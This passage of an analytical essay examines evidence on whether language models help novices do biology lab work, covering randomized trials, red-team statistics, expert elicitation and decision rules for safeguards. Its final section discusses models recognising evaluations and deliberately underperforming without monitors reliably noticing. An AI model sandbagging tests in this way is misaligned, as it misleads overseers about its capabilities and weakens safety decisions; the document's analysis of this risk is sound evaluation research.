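The study's headline gain of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times, which is still a large effect. The 95% range for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect. On the virology test, the novices with models slightly outscored the virologists.

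On most of the benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. On another set of laboratory questions, the scores were 42% and 61%, respectively. A novice who copied the best model's answer every time would have beaten most of the participants.

Part of the explanation is that the participants could not tell good answers from bad ones. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring helps on a benchmark where the model is usually right and a mistake affects only one question, but acting on one confidently worded wrong answer in a laboratory can waste weeks.

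People scored 28% on a very hard general test, and the best model scored 21%. But a few participants had found some of the questions online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on the test early, so this result is weak evidence that people add something.

In one long virology task, novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had given everybody the published paper the task was based on, so participants only needed to interpret it. The result is hard to read because the instructions accidentally left out a required section and the models refused some requests. Even so, it fits the idea that models help less when somebody has already found the right source. Measured uplift will be smaller in a trial that gives both groups good materials than in one where participants search for themselves.

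### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest laboratory trial so far, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial tested 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological science. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

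All participants received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, so neither group started with an advantage in that skill. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The laboratory had all the necessary equipment, but nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a procedure. They received only an objective for each task and had to pick suitable materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The models had no safety filters, so the results reflect the models' capability and are limited evidence of what users of the public services could have obtained.

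The controls were much tighter than in most planning trials. Participants used devices that the researchers supplied, with all known language models blocked for the internet group. Only four people in that group later reported using AI occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. After the trial, but before they learned this, they lowered the pass mark for one task because they had given participants too little material to reach the original mark reliably.

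All the tasks used low-risk materials. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
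| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of a product | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with access to AI models and five people without access completed the core tasks. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead.

The overlap between tasks supports the earlier point about shared skill. In the internet group, about 12% of participants produced the virus and about 18% assembled the DNA. If the two successes had been unrelated, about 2% would have done both, but 6.6% did. Some participants were better at laboratory work than others, so multiplying the separate success rates would have given an estimate about three times too low.

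The model group's largest advantage over the internet group was in growing cells. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant at the usual level (p = 0.025). However, the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and a correction for four would have required a p-value below 0.0125. The results suggest uplift on this one task but do not prove it.

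People with AI models also got further on average when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the sixth step of a task has normally completed the first five, so an early lead can carry over into several later comparisons. In a statistical model that accounted for this, the probability that AI helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

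Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with access to models lowered their opinion of how much the models had helped, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone perform a technique may teach a novice more than reading a good description of it, which fits the idea that some of the skill novices lack is hard to put into words.

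### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Outside forecasters also overestimated success. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group.

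In the internet group, 5 of 76 people succeeded. The model group needed at least 13 successes among 77 people, or 17%, for the improvement to be statistically significant. That is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the models would have had to raise the true completion rate to about 21%, more than three times the rate without them.

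The researchers' calculation leads to a similar conclusion. If the models had doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

The observed completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. A developer whose threshold for concern is a doubling of the completion rate could not use this trial to show that the models fell below that threshold.

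The trial is more informative about the kind of result Righetti imagined in his calculation of epidemic risk, where a model raises graduates' success rate by 10 percentage points. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with models to about 7 points better, so a 10-point gain on this sequence looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025. The trial does not refute Righetti's scenario, which concerned a more demanding procedure and three months instead of two, but it does suggest that those models had not produced the increase on which his estimate depends.

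To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the results with initial assumptions to give a probability for each possible size of effect. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any improvement. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which gave them more freedom than a registered plan would have. Other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the choice probably did not create the result.

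Applying the 1.42 to each of the three core tasks and multiplying would overstate the gain, at nearly threefold. The tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement. For example, 55% of people already succeed at growing cells, so no tool can raise that rate by more than 1.8 times. Success is also correlated across tasks, because able people tend to complete several. The model's direct estimate for the sequence accounts for both and is much lower.

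The pooled data most likely reflect a modest gain, but no gain and a doubling are both still possible. A trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), so the larger trial might cost about $6 million if costs rose in proportion to its size. A trial with easier tasks, or a longer one in which more people finished, could achieve the same precision with fewer participants.

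### Wrong advice in the transcripts

The low completion rates seemed to support the view that practical skill is the main obstacle. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. It looked as though most of them had a workable plan but failed to carry it out in the laboratory.

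Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that this was largely a mistake. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants who had been counted as correct had requested several components, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. The team recounted by what each person used in the final attempt.

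| Outcome for the 77 people with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Nearly twice as many people failed because their plan was unworkable as failed at the bench with a workable plan. The models often gave wrong advice about choosing the components and the method, even though people can do this work entirely on a computer, where one would expect a language model to be most useful. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

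Twelve of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded (41%). If all 60 who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That difference would have been statistically significant. The 32% is optimistic, because the people who found a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise treat 41% as the highest plausible success rate for the hands-on part.

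The recount covers one task and only the people who had models, so it can't show whether the internet group made fewer planning mistakes. But it does show that bad advice from the models was an obstacle in the trial, along with participants' lack of tacit knowledge. Developers can fix bad advice much more easily than a novice can gain experience. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so they expect future trials to find greater uplift.

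Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that inexperience is a weak form of protection because the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational skills. The trial gives this some support. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which experts had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five in either group completed the tasks that followed, even with a fully equipped laboratory and the materials at hand. The trial deliberately did not test whether participants could obtain the laboratory and materials themselves, as an attacker working alone would have to.

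### Smaller laboratory studies

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot study in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a routine procedure on harmless material. Some used an AI reasoning model and others used only the internet. The study was too small to estimate uplift reliably, but it revealed a kind of error that written tests miss. A model's instructions included pressing a red button on a piece of equipment that had no such button, which caused a lot of confusion. Such errors became less common when the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1 with a feature for extended web research.

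The answer about the red button would probably not have lost marks on a written test, because a marker who had never seen the machine could easily have accepted it, but in the laboratory it stopped the work. Models that can see the equipment through a camera should make fewer such mistakes, but in Active Site's trial about 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported more worrying results in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory procedure for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet. The institute checked feasibility in a real laboratory. It also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and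 that models were more useful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting.

These findings conflict less with Active Site's than they seem to. The fivefold gain was in writing feasible procedures rather than carrying them out, and novices in the computer-based study also improved several times over. The finding that novices can succeed with a model does not show that the model caused their success. In Active Site's trial, four people with models completed the core tasks, but so did five without them. To judge the institute's claim, readers would need a comparison group's success rate and the size of both groups. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including the institute's, as small, short or both.

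The troubleshooting result may be the most important of the three if it holds up, because help with diagnosing failures can make success more likely at several steps. However, a model that gives better advice than an expert when someone describes the problem well may be of little use to a novice who cannot describe it.

### The missing trial with newer models

All the human evidence here comes from studies of models that developers have since replaced. Participants in Active Site's trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The computer-based study used models of much the same generation, and the Los Alamos pilot used an older one. The institute's findings appeared before any of the 2026 models. As with the planning trials, the gains probably still hold, but the lack of a detectable gain in the laboratory may not, especially if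 newer models have stopped making the planning mistakes that held many participants back.

Supporters of the barriers-first view can fairly conclude that models with high test scores did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025. The models in the trial already outscored virologists on written troubleshooting, yet any effect on completing the core tasks was probably smaller than experts had forecast. The trial does not show that a lack of practical skill alone stopped the participants, or that the barrier will remain when models give better advice.

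Developers who take precautions can point out that the trial does not rule out a doubling of the success rate and that people with models tended to get further. The trial is a rare check on a precautionary decision, because it included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under precautionary safeguards a month earlier. The result neither shows that the safeguards were necessary nor rules out the uplift that worried Anthropic. Developers cannot claim that a score of 60% on the virology test means that today's models give novices meaningful help in the laboratory, because nobody has published a measurement of that.

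No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by late November 2026. OpenAI's own tests have moved towards laboratory work but do not involve novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself on harmless stand-ins. The workflow is simulated, so the evaluation can show whether the model plans and adapts well, but not whether its instructions would work with real equipment and samples.

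The AI Security Institute, which already studies novices in laboratories, may be a likelier host for such a trial than the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government announced the lab in October 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as access to models and computing. According to the announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The institute received a further £120 million in the same round of funding, which *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) mistakenly reports in euros.

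The main obstacle to running more trials is probably a shortage of people who can run them, not money. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, but it cost less than one well-known biology benchmark, which METR puts at $2.9 million. METR puts the virology test at about $0.4 million. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says the shortage of people is the larger problem, and recommends a new trial every six months or so, independent of model releases. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether these trials overstate or understate the effect of AI outside them.

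A second trial of the same design would not show whether test scores predict success in the laboratory. Participants in the first trial could switch freely between models with different scores, so it provides only one point of comparison. A better design would give separate groups models that score, for example, 30%, 45% and 60% on the virology test, and give another group only the internet. If completion rose steadily with the score, developers could use the test to predict uplift from the next model, at least within the range of scores tested. If completion jumped only once the models stopped making a particular planning mistake, a test for that mistake would be a better warning than the overall score.

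## Combining expert judgement with red-team results

Until someone runs a trial like that, assessors have to judge new models from the evidence they have: benchmark scores, red-team transcripts, perhaps a human trial of an older model, and specialists' opinions. Two assessors can agree on each piece of this evidence and still disagree about whether a developer should apply safeguards, because they combine the evidence differently.

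### What a red team can prove

A single red-team success proves that people using this model, under these conditions, can produce a plan that specialists consider workable. Gupta and colleagues describe red-teaming as useful for such "existence proofs" but not as a stable basis for deciding whether a model helps non-experts in general more than public tools do. The team might have managed equally well with a search engine, or been unusually skilled or lucky. If one of 15 attempts succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.2% to 32%.

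Failures only limit how often success could occur. If each attempt has a chance r of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with n failures at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 attempts without a success, the limit r is about 18%. Fifteen attempts is a realistic size for a red-team exercise, since RAND's early study had 15 cells, but a model that let almost one attacker in five succeed would be a disaster. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% would take almost 3,000.

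Even the 18% limit assumes that the attempts are independent. If five people make three attempts each and repeat the same approach every time, the fifteen attempts count as only about five, and the limit rises to 45%. The limit also applies only to attempts like the ones in the exercise. A group with more time or better laboratory skills could have a higher success rate.

Specialists can estimate quantities that no red team can test, but hardly anyone can check their answers, so how an organiser collects and combines those answers matters a great deal.

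### From private estimates to a group estimate

If an organiser asks a room of specialists for a probability, the first or most senior person to speak may influence the others. Structured elicitation is designed to prevent this. In the Delphi method, which Murray and colleagues adapted for risk modelling, participants give anonymous estimates and a facilitator passes on their reasons, usually to reach consensus. Participants do not normally debate each other directly.

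The IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate, adds a discussion. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out its steps:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert studies the problem alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate.
3. The organisers combine the estimates and show the experts the results.
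4. The experts discuss their reasoning with a facilitator.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers pool these mathematically.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, experts gave a lower value, an upper value and a best estimate, and their second-round answers counted as final. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the same protocol to rank emerging issues. Its organisers did not seek consensus and kept scores anonymous in both rounds, so that peer pressure would not distort them.

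The discussion also shows when people have understood a question differently. In a survey that Righetti consulted, estimates of whether a release would grow into an epidemic fell into two clusters. Many respondents seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures. Averaging the clusters would have mixed answers to two different questions and produced a number that hardly anyone believed.

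### Why the pooling rule matters

Suppose three specialists put the chance that a new model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack in the next ten years at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 3.7%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 1%. If the developer's limit is 2%, the model exceeds it under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean.

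The two means are sensitive to different kinds of outlier.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 10.4% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 1% |

The arithmetic mean is defensible when the specialists hold rival theories and the assessor can't tell which is right. If each of the three theories is equally likely to be correct, the overall probability is the mean of the three estimates, 3.7%. This figure is also the right one for calculating expected harm, because most of the expected deaths come from the case in which the most worried specialist is right.

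The geometric mean makes more sense when experts are estimating the same quantity from similar evidence and their errors tend to be multiplicative, because one person's tenfold overestimate then cancels another's tenfold underestimate. It suits questions such as how many people have a certain kind of training. But a single estimate of zero makes the result zero, regardless of the other estimates.

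Experts often disagree about biological misuse because they hold different views of the risk, not because they make random errors around a shared view. For example, one may think that the need for practical skill stops nearly every novice, while another thinks it stops very few. The arithmetic mean of their estimates therefore seems the better default for decisions about safeguards, although one careless high estimate can dominate it. Organisers should choose the rule for combining estimates before they see the answers, because otherwise they could pick the rule that produces the decision they want.

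They should also report the spread of the answers. Three answers of 1% have the same geometric mean as the three above, which differ by a factor of 100. When specialists disagree that much, finding out why may be more useful than calculating the mean more precisely.

Pooling can hide disagreement between experts even when each gives a range. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for researchers who run rare-disease trials, describes two ways to pool. One averages the experts' lower, best and upper values separately. The other turns each expert's answer into a probability distribution and mixes the distributions, which is harder but may perform better. If one expert's 90% range is 0.01% to 0.1% and another's is 1% to 10%, averaging the ends gives about 0.5% to 5%, which excludes the first expert's whole range. Mixing the distributions gives about 0.01% to 8%, which covers most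 of both ranges.

Another option is to give more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers. Such questions are rare in this field, but Active Site's laboratory trial provided some. In the trial, 6.6% of novices with the internet and 5.2% of novices with models succeeded. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%, while virologists' medians were 30% and 40%. The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and predicting a trial is a different skill from predicting an epidemic. Weighting by accuracy would also have made little difference, since the most accurate fifth of the forecasters initially put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample.

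### Updating an estimate, and counting evidence twice

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine an expert estimate with a test result. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if true ÷ chance of the result if false)

Suppose specialists estimate a 20% chance that a model gives novices meaningful help, or odds of 0.25 (20% ÷ 80%). A red team then makes 15 attempts and produces at least one workable plan. The organisers had estimated a 60% chance of this result if the model gave meaningful help, and a 15% chance if it did not, because a capable team sometimes succeeds anyway. The result is therefore four times as likely if the model helps. Multiplying the original odds by four gives odds of 1, or a probability of 50%.

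If the red team had produced no workable plan, the multiplier would have been 40% ÷ 85%, or about 0.47, and the probability would have fallen to about 11%, so either result changes the estimate but neither is conclusive.

Now suppose the specialists had already read the red team's report and raised their estimate from 20% to 50% because of it. An assessor who applies the multiplier again gets 80%, although there is no new evidence. Several documents can easily repeat the same finding, so an assessor can make this mistake without noticing.

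Experts should see some test results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, points out that experts struggle to make informed judgements without data to calibrate on. It is better to record what each expert has seen, and to ask in advance how a future result would change their estimate, than to withhold all the results.

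Parry and colleagues did something close to this. Before telling their 77 forecasters the outcome of the laboratory trial, they asked how various results would affect the risk of a major outbreak. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters, who by then knew the outcome, answered a second one. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 0.2% already reflects the trial result, so an assessor who lowered it further because novices did badly would be counting the trial twice.

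The forecasters also agreed more closely the second time, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

Later assessors can use the forecasters' answers about future trials as a rule for updating risk estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk. This smaller increase is plausible because the forecast covered accidental as well as deliberate releases, and novices' success in the laboratory affects only part of that total.

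### Two exercises with real experts

In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review his model of lone attackers. He recruited specialists he could reach but deliberately included people with differing published views. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, recommended the superforecasters, and he did not know their opinions. He advised everyone to spend about five hours on the review, and paid specialists $1,000 and superforecasters $400.

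The participants first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning. They gave a low and a high value for each parameter, saw the estimate the model produced from these values, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. Righetti circulated a summary of the answers and reasons, and everyone could then revise their answers.

The reviewers' median estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic was 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% in the scenario where AI helps with laboratory work and planning. Righetti's own estimates were 0.15% and about 1%. The similarity gives some reassurance that he had not made an obvious mistake, but it only weakly confirms the numbers, because his draft may have anchored the reviewers. He acknowledges this trade-off between informing people and influencing them.

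The medians also hide strong disagreement. For some parameters, one participant's 90% range did not overlap with another's. The published group range for the AI scenario, 0.1% to 3.3%, runs from the median of participants' low values to the median of their high values, so it describes a typical participant's uncertainty and leaves out much of the disagreement between participants. Taking the median of each quantity separately can also make related results change by very different proportions. Among the six specialists, the median probability tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year.

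The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more people and did not first show them an author's estimate. Its 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how this would change under 13 scenarios for what AI could do. Righetti had consulted their answers when choosing his parameters.

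The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top-performing team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, but fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against attempts to bypass the safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

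Participants underestimated how quickly models would improve. Most expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, they found that it had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models had probably also reached a second milestone, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

When Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters later in 2025, after models had met the condition, the median forecast for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% implied by the experts' earlier estimate. The two groups of respondents were not identical, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. New safeguards could also explain part of the gap. Still, a fivefold increase should have been visible. The most likely explanation is that forecasters found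 the test result less alarming once it had arrived and no epidemic had followed, which makes it hard to rely on forecasts of what the risk will be if a score reaches a given level.

People underestimated how quickly models would improve on written tests and overestimated how well novices with models would do in the laboratory. An assessor therefore can't correct for expert error by always adjusting estimates in the same direction.

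### Three rules for reaching a decision

Under the simplest rule, any alarming result triggers safeguards. Under a second, safeguards apply if the evidence as a whole makes the danger seem likely enough. Under a third, the evidence goes into a risk model, and safeguards apply if the resulting probability exceeds a limit.

Take an invented model, E, with these results:

- It scores above the expert mark on a written virology test.
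- One of 15 red-team attempts produces a workable plan.
- In a trial of harmless laboratory work, 14 of 100 novices with the model succeed, compared with 10 of 100 without it. The 95% range for the difference runs from 5 points worse to 13 points better.
- Three specialists who have read these results put the chance that E contributes to a mass-casualty attack within ten years at 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

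For the second rule, suppose the assessor starts from a 20% chance that E gives meaningful help, defined as a true gain of 10 points in the trial. The written test barely changes this, because its multiplier is 1.1 if every helpful model and nine in ten unhelpful ones would pass it. The red team's success has a multiplier of 4, as before. The trial's multiplier is about 0.6, because a measured gain of 4 points is somewhat more likely if the true gain is zero than if it is 10. Together, the three results raise the probability to about 41%, provided they are independent of one another given whether the model helps.

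| Rule | Reading of the results | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarming result | The written test and the red team both raise an alarm | Safeguards |
| Weight of evidence, with a standard of "more likely than not" | 41% chance of meaningful help | No safeguards |
| Modelled probability, with a limit of 2% | 3.7% with the arithmetic mean, 1% with the geometric mean | Depends on the pooling rule |

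The second decision looks wrong because of the standard used. The 41% is far above both break-even points, 0.2% and 4%, from the earlier comparison of expected losses. An assessor who weighs evidence therefore has to state what probability is enough, or the rule can support almost any decision.

Treating any alarm as sufficient is quick, and outsiders can easily check whether a developer has followed the rule. But false alarms accumulate over several tests, as they do over several measures in one trial. The rule also gives developers a reason to run fewer tests, unless someone else decides which tests they must run.

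The rules would give different results for the Amazon trial. Experts rated enough of the model-assisted biological plans as expert-level to exceed one of the study's criteria, but the trial did not find material uplift in biology. If any alarm were enough to require safeguards, Amazon would have had to add them for biology. Gupta and colleagues instead recommend separating preliminary signals from confirmed findings.

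A modelled limit makes the assumptions explicit, but the number may be too imprecise to set a limit. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold, and they recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes replacing the assumed values in its cyber model with estimates from an IDEA exercise, together with incident data and audited tests of safeguards. That would give the numbers a better basis but might not narrow the range.

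Jackson and colleagues add that a risk model can be good enough for one decision and inadequate for another. Most models cover only some of the ways in which harm could occur, so they tend to give a lower bound on the total. A lower bound can still help a developer choose between two safeguards, but a threshold for action requires a cautious upper estimate. Jackson and colleagues also favour building several models with different assumptions. Two models' estimates of expected harm might differ by a factor of ten, but if both rank three safeguards in the same order, the developer still knows which to adopt first.

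The choice of rule should probably depend on how easily the developer can reverse the decision. One credible warning seems enough to justify temporary safeguards on a hosted model, since the developer can loosen them if later evidence is reassuring. The developer can't undo publishing a model's weights, so publication should require agreement between several kinds of evidence and a modelled risk below the limit even at the pessimistic end of the range. Under this approach, the developer of model E would add safeguards and keep the weights private.

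### Few experts, and much they cannot say

All three rules depend on specialists, if only to judge whether a red team's plan would work. Jackson and colleagues report that people who know both a risk domain and AI development well are even rarer than domain experts, so the same people appear in several studies. Gary Ackerman, one of Righetti's six specialists, also led the work on the Nemesys benchmark and co-wrote the Amazon trial. Righetti co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, used its data in his own model, and then had five of the survey's participants review the result. This overlap isn't improper in a small field, but four studies that agree may represent far fewer than four independent opinions.

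Secrecy makes the problem worse, because structured elicitation relies on people sharing their reasons, and some of the best reasons in biosecurity are too sensitive to share. Righetti gives little detail on why he thinks a release would or would not spread, and offers more only to some decision-makers on request, so readers have to take his estimate largely on trust. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and values. This would let people outside the developer check the reasoning, but only a small group could do so.

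Specialists need to be paid, but a tester who hopes for another contract may hesitate to report that a product is dangerous. Testers could also be biased towards alarming findings if these attract research grants. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' study thought that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit its models. That is hard to arrange when only a handful of organisations can do the work, so a more practical minimum is a fee that doesn't depend on the result, as in SecureBio's terms.

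### AI systems as simulated experts

Language models could ease the shortage of experts by standing in for them. They are cheap, and a developer could consult them again for every release. Murray and colleagues have already tried this in cyber risk modelling. According to Jackson and colleagues, some recent work finds that simulated experts' estimates correlate closely with those of human experts. Other work finds that different models give inconsistent answers and favour situations that are common in their training data. This bias matters here because an unprecedented biological catastrophe would be very unlike those situations.

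Correlation with human experts is also limited evidence that a model forecasts well. If the model has read the experts' published forecasts, it may be repeating them, and pooling its answers with theirs would count the same forecasts twice. Asking one model to play 50 specialists doesn't produce 50 independent estimates. The spread of its answers would mostly reflect the instructions, and treating them as independent could make the result look far more certain than it is.

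Using simulated experts can also be circular, because the system that estimates the danger may be closely related to the one being assessed. Jackson and colleagues conclude that these problems call for validation and human oversight but do not rule the method out. For now, simulated experts seem most useful for finding gaps in an argument or inconsistent estimates before human experts meet, and their answers should not be counted as additional expert judgements.

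### Models that recognise tests

A red team's failures are informative only if the model was trying to help. If the model recognised the test, it might have held back. Fifteen failures would then still put an upper limit of 18% on its success rate in tests, but not on its success rate in ordinary use.

Current evidence shows that a model can deliberately underperform in evaluations, but not how often this happens. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform when instructed to, without monitors reliably noticing, but this does not show that Astra holds back on its own initiative. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants were concerned about models' awareness of evaluations, but do not say how common such awareness is. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for deliberate underperformance by subtracting a known amount from a model's failures.

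An assessor can still work out how much the possibility would matter. In the earlier example, a failed red-team exercise lowered the chance of meaningful help from 20% to about 11%. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a helpful model would recognise the exercise and perform like an unhelpful model. The same failure then lowers the probability only to about 16%. If a helpful model would always do this, the failure provides no information and the probability stays at 20%.

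A model's successes are harder to dismiss than its failures, because a workable plan is workable even if the model detected the test. Test awareness therefore mainly weakens reassuring results, which a developer needs to justify relaxing safeguards or releasing weights. Before relying on such results, testers could give the model the same harmless task twice, once in an obvious test and once as what looks like a customer's ordinary request. A much better score on the ordinary-looking request would show that the obvious test had understated the model's ability. Equal scores would be less conclusive, since the model might have detected that both were tests.
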